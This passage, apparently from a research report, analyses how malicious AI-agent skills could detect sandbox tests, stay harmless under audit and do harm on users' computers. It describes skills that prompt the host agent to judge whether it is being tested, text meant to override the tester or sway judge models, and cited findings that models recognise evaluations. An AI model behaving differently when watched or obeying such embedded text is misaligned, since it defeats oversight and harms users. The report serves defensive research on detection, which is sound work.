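The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Runs that share a date, machine and model will all miss harm that appears only with a different one. If a skill does harm only in December, 299 runs on one night in July count as only one test of the date.

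### When test runs don't resemble real use

The bound of 3/n applies to runs like the tester's. It applies to users' runs only if the test runs resemble them, as a random sample of users' runs would.

For a test-aware skill, the probability of harm on each run (p) can be 0 in the sandbox and 1 on a user's computer. After 299 clean runs, the tester would calculate that the skill does harm less than 1% of the time, even though it does harm every time a user runs it. The estimate is valid only for the sandbox, so another thousand runs there would make the tester more confident without revealing the harm.

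Repeating a test becomes useful again if the skill can't distinguish some of the runs from real use. If the share of such runs is r, and the skill does harm in all of them, n runs expose it with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 in 20, a tester needs 59 runs, or about two and a half hours, for a 95% chance of exposing the skill. If the skill does harm in only a tenth of the runs it can't distinguish from real use, the tester needs 598 runs, or about 25 hours.

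No published experiment appears to have run a test-aware agent skill in a sandbox. The closest is in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which reports that two versions of a harmful update to an agent's tool each passed all five sandbox audits and then did harm in all five ordinary runs.

Five runs in each setting are few but enough to show a difference. By the same arithmetic as in the table, the harm rate for each version is at most 45% in the sandbox and at least 55% in ordinary use. The sandbox otherwise performed well, raising an alarm in all 30 audits of harmful updates that were not test-aware and in none of 30 audits of harmless versions. But the researchers built both the update and the sandbox, which adapted SkillDetonate's method, so the result shows that a test-aware component is possible but doesn't show how often one would get past SkillDetonate itself.

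Ji and colleagues and Li and colleagues report high recall on disguised skills, but those skills still misbehave in a sandbox, so the results don't show that tests can catch a skill that behaves well under test.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Ji and colleagues compare the problem to a classic result about computer viruses, and cite Fred Cohen's *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1987). Cohen's argument is a proof by contradiction:

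1. Suppose somebody has a program D that examines any other program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus, meaning a program that spreads by copying itself into others.
2. An attacker writes a program C that includes a copy of D and uses it to examine C itself.
3. If D answers "virus", C stops without spreading. If D answers "not a virus", C spreads.
4. D is therefore wrong about C whichever answer it gives, so no such D can exist.

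The same argument applies to theft or any other harm that a program can either commit or refrain from, and to detectors that run the program. Suppose D is a sandbox with a time limit, and C begins by testing itself in D. The outer test reaches its limit while C is still waiting for the inner one, so D returns its default answer for a timeout. If that answer is "safe", C receives it in real use and does harm. If it is "harmful", C never does anything, and D has raised a false alarm.

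Cohen's argument rules out only a detector that always gives a correct yes or no, so a detector can avoid the contradiction by answering "unresolved". A detector can also catch every harmful program if it sometimes flags harmless ones, as a detector that flags everything would.

The theorem implies little in practice. It shows that every detector fails on at least one program, but not how many real skills are like that program. A detector could still catch 99.9% of published malicious skills. A user's computer can also still block harm as it happens. For example, a firewall that allows connections only to approved addresses can stop an upload to any other address without predicting whether the skill will attempt it.

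Ji and colleagues conclude that no dynamic test is guaranteed to reveal every behaviour an attacker has hidden behind a condition, so testers can reduce the problem but not solve it. That conclusion doesn't really depend on Cohen's result, because testers have time for only a limited number of runs and an attacker can choose from unlimited conditions.

The programs in Cohen's argument do the same thing each time they start from the same state with the same inputs, but two agents may read the same SKILL.md and act differently. Whether a skill does harm may therefore have no single correct answer until the tester specifies an agent.

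### What malware analysts learned

Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues (2026), in *Evasive Intelligence*, draw lessons from malware for testing AI agents. Malware writers were already disguising their files from scanners in the 1980s. When analysts began to run suspicious programs in sandboxes, malware writers made programs that looked for signs of analysis and, if they found any, crashed, stalled or imitated harmless software. Analysts then made their sandboxes more realistic and attackers found subtler signs, and after decades neither side has won.

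A program can observe the sandbox it is tested in and change its behaviour in response. Comparing the sandbox record with one from a real computer helps, but the second record may also be misleading, because the program may be avoiding a monitor there too. Even an accurate record can be ambiguous. For example, a scheduled task may keep malware running after a restart, or it may be ordinary automation.

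*Evasive Intelligence* discusses agents whose behaviour might change under evaluation. It argues by analogy and reports no experiment of its own. Aonzo and colleagues say such evasion becomes plausible when an agent works over several steps, can inspect its surroundings, and gains something by appearing safe.

A skill seems to meet these conditions easily. Its host agent works in steps and has tools for inspecting the computer, and a marketplace lists only skills that pass its checks. The comparison with malware is also closer for skills than for agents, because a person writes a predatory skill to do harm, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether a model has goals of its own.

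### What natural language adds

Ordinary malware has to contain its own check for a sandbox. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can instead ask the agent to work out whether it is in a test and act accordingly. A skill may also contain text intended to override the tester's request, so that the agent stops early, postpones the harmful step or carries out a harmless version of it.

An agent may be good at recognising tests because it understands what it reads. A script can look for signs of a virtual machine, but an agent can also notice that the documents in a folder seem invented. Aonzo and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who found that simple classifiers could use the internal states of open models to tell test prompts from real ones. They also cite Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), who report that models' ability to recognise tests grows predictably with size. If these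 findings carry over to skill tests, a stronger model in the sandbox might follow the skill's instructions more reliably but also recognise the test more often.

The tester's instructions can make the test obvious. Truong-Le and colleagues, for example, tell the agent to skip dangerous steps, so none of their runs looks like ordinary use to the agent.

A skill can also try to influence the model that judges the run. The record that the judge reads often includes text from the skill, and Ji and colleagues cite several studies in which misleading text swayed models acting as judges or guards. Testers can limit this with fixed rules, as SkillDetonate does, or by ignoring the agent's account of what it did, as SkillSentry's verifier does. They can also keep the record and have a second model judge it. But a second judge can't find an upload the agent never attempted, so influence over the agent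 is the more serious problem.

### More realistic and varied environments

A skill has fewer signs of a test to react to if the sandbox looks like a user's computer. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) presents a tool that builds an environment for each skill. It works out which files, accounts and services the skill might use, then writes a plausible user request. Before the run, it adds the files, fake passwords and saved agent memory that the request calls for. If the skill needs an application the sandbox lacks, such as an email program, a stand-in records what the skill tries to do with it. When a run fails before reaching the intended part of the skill, a model looks for the cause, repairs the setup and tries again.

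Lan and Xiao's tool caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless ones. In a second experiment, an automated attacker rewrote 20 malicious skills over several rounds to get them past static scanners. Two scanners that had caught all 20 at the start caught none after one or two rounds, while the tool still caught 19 or 20.

That is strong evidence that the tool works against disguise, but the attacker chose each new version by the static scanners' scores and never used feedback from the sandbox. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the tool would handle a test-aware skill. Some of the tool's success also comes from reading code rather than observing behaviour. In the paper's main example, the agent read a harmful script and refused to run it, and the tool flagged the skill for containing the script.

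Realism has practical limits too. A computer in daily use contains years of files, messages and logins that are consistent with one another, and a tester can't copy a real one without exposing somebody's data. Aonzo and colleagues suggest using services that behave like the real ones but don't carry out irreversible actions such as payments, though a skill might still notice that a payment never went through.

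They also recommend repeating a test in several different setups and reporting the worst result, because an average would hide a skill that does harm in only one setup out of ten. Model fees shouldn't be a major obstacle, since Kan and colleagues estimate them at less than one US cent per sandbox audit.

False alarms are a bigger problem. If each setup had a 2% false-positive rate and the errors were independent, testing in ten setups would wrongly flag 18% of harmless skills. In a marketplace where 0.16% of skills are harmful, fewer than 1% of the flagged skills would then be harmful, even if the tests caught every harmful skill. The combined false-positive rate would probably be lower in practice, because a harmless password manager that triggers an alarm in one setup is likely to trigger it in the others.

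### Randomised tests

If the date, username, files and request change from run to run, an attacker can't prepare for one known test. Ji and colleagues suggest varying the wording of the tester's request, and Aonzo and colleagues recommend repeating tests at unpredictable times after release. These retests are especially useful against a skill that delays its harmful behaviour, because its author can't know when testing has ended.

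Randomisation covers only what the tester thinks to vary. If every run uses the same monitoring software or an account with no history, a skill can detect the test from that and behave well.

Random testing also rarely meets a narrow condition. Suppose a skill steals only from one company, which owns one in a million of the computers the tester might imitate. The tester would need about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of exposing the skill, which would take one machine more than 14 years at 153 seconds per run. If the company's name is in the skill's files, reading them could reveal it in seconds. Random testing is more useful for broad conditions, such as a particular day of the week.

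### Agents that force every branch

Ji and colleagues propose an agent that would carry out every instruction in a skill, including any harmful step the skill reserves for real use, so the sandbox wouldn't need to be convincing. The idea comes from X-Force, a tool for ordinary programs that Peng and colleagues published in 2014, but there are no results yet for skills.

If the agent followed every instruction literally, it would also obey one telling it to stop. It would therefore need to take instructions from the tester on which steps to attempt and from the skill on how to perform them. A skill's author could try to make the agent confuse the two.

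A skill may also have too many combinations of conditions to test. Twenty independent yes-or-no conditions allow 1,048,576 combinations, which would take one machine about five years to run. Testing each condition separately, both ways, takes only 40 runs but can miss harm that needs two particular conditions together. Prose instructions are even harder to cover, because a phrase such as "use your judgement" doesn't specify the branches to test.

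Forced runs can also produce false alarms. A cleanup skill might be written to delete files only after the user agrees. If the agent deletes them without that agreement during a forced run, the record shows harm that the skill was written to prevent. A forced run shows that the skill contains a harmful action, but a tester still has to find out whether a real user could trigger it. Forced runs also can't reveal instructions that a server sends later.

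### Treating a sandbox check as a warning sign

A skill that formats documents has little reason to find out whether somebody is testing it. In their static rules, Truong-Le and colleagues give techniques for avoiding analysis the highest of three severity levels, the same level they give to sending out the machine's settings. Aonzo and colleagues would treat repeated checks of the system, the clock or the tools as a sign of risk and limit what such checks can reveal.

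However, ordinary software does similar things. An installer checks the operating system, a calendar skill has to read the date, and the agents in the control runs by Pandey and colleagues read environment variables even when no skill was present.

Even a fairly specific warning sign would flag mostly harmless skills. Suppose 80 of 100,000 skills are test-aware and 1% of the harmless ones make similar checks. A rule that flagged every such check would find all 80 but also flag about 1,000 harmless skills, so only about 7% of the flagged skills would be test-aware. A flag would therefore be a good reason to test a skill more thoroughly, but a poor basis for banning it.

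The rule would also miss checks that leave no trace. If the agent concludes from the request and the files it has already read that it is in a test, it doesn't have to run a command that a monitor could record.

### Treating missing coverage as unresolved

A tester can't always make a skill reveal itself, but can avoid calling it safe. SkillSentry has its "unresolved" verdict, and Lan and Xiao use "uncertain". *From Instructions to Exploits* lists the cases it classes as "inconclusive":

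- The run never reached the suspicious part of the skill.
- The agent refused to use the skill or failed to start it.
- The run exceeded its time limit.
- The monitoring was incomplete.
- The evidence was too weak to confirm the suspicion or to reject it.

This helps only with gaps the tester knows about. If nothing in the files arouses suspicion, the tester has no test to leave unresolved, and a skill that detects testing can receive the same verdict as a harmless one.

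The marketplace also has to decide what to do with unresolved skills. Listing them lets harmful ones through, but blocking them also excludes legitimate skills that need a paid account or unusual hardware. If 10% of 100,000 skills were unresolved and each took ten minutes to review, one person would need about 42 working weeks. The marketplace could instead list these skills with a warning and deny them access to passwords until somebody has reviewed them.

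### Evidence in the files and the cost to the attacker

A test-aware skill has to store a condition that distinguishes tests from real use. If the condition is in a readable script, a reviewer may find code that uploads data in one case but not in another. In the experiment by Kan and colleagues, a static review rejected the readable version of the test-aware update but accepted the disguised one. Each version was judged only once, but the result suggests that an attacker may have to hide the condition from reviewers as well as the harm from the sandbox.

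Disguised code can itself be a clue, so a marketplace could refuse any skill with files that reviewers can't read. According to Ji and colleagues, a similar rule would make hiding code harder but would also block legitimate skills that include binary files. When Kan and colleagues tested NVIDIA's SkillSpector, it rejected all three harmful packages with disguised code, but also all 20 legitimate updates with code protected in the same way.

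A condition written in prose may be readable and still look innocent, because many honest skills distinguish between trial runs and live use. The Coda skill's rules treated interactive sessions differently from automated scripts. If the condition is on the attacker's server, the skill's files may contain only a link.

Evasion also reduces the number of victims an attacker can reach. Suppose that 30% of a skill's users run their agents in containers that resemble a sandbox. A skill that stays harmless in any such container can't steal from those users. The attacker can make the check narrower to reach more of them, but then some tests will also look like real use. Aonzo and colleagues observe that virtual machines have become so common that testing is harder to distinguish from real use, and they think this makes the problem worse. But it also works against the attacker, because malware that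 avoids every virtual machine now misses many real targets.

The attacker also risks discovery. Once a victim reports a theft, investigators can copy the victim's setup and look for what triggered it. If the attacker has published hundreds of copies of the skill, as in the ClawHavoc campaign, one report could expose them all. Targeting a single company avoids most of this risk but limits the number of victims, so it makes sense mainly when the target is valuable.

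Most attackers currently have little reason to accept these drawbacks. The checks that the main marketplaces describe publicly don't involve running a skill with an agent, and changing a skill after its review is easier than making it recognise a test. So the apparent absence of test-aware skills is weak evidence that they would stay rare if sandbox testing became routine.
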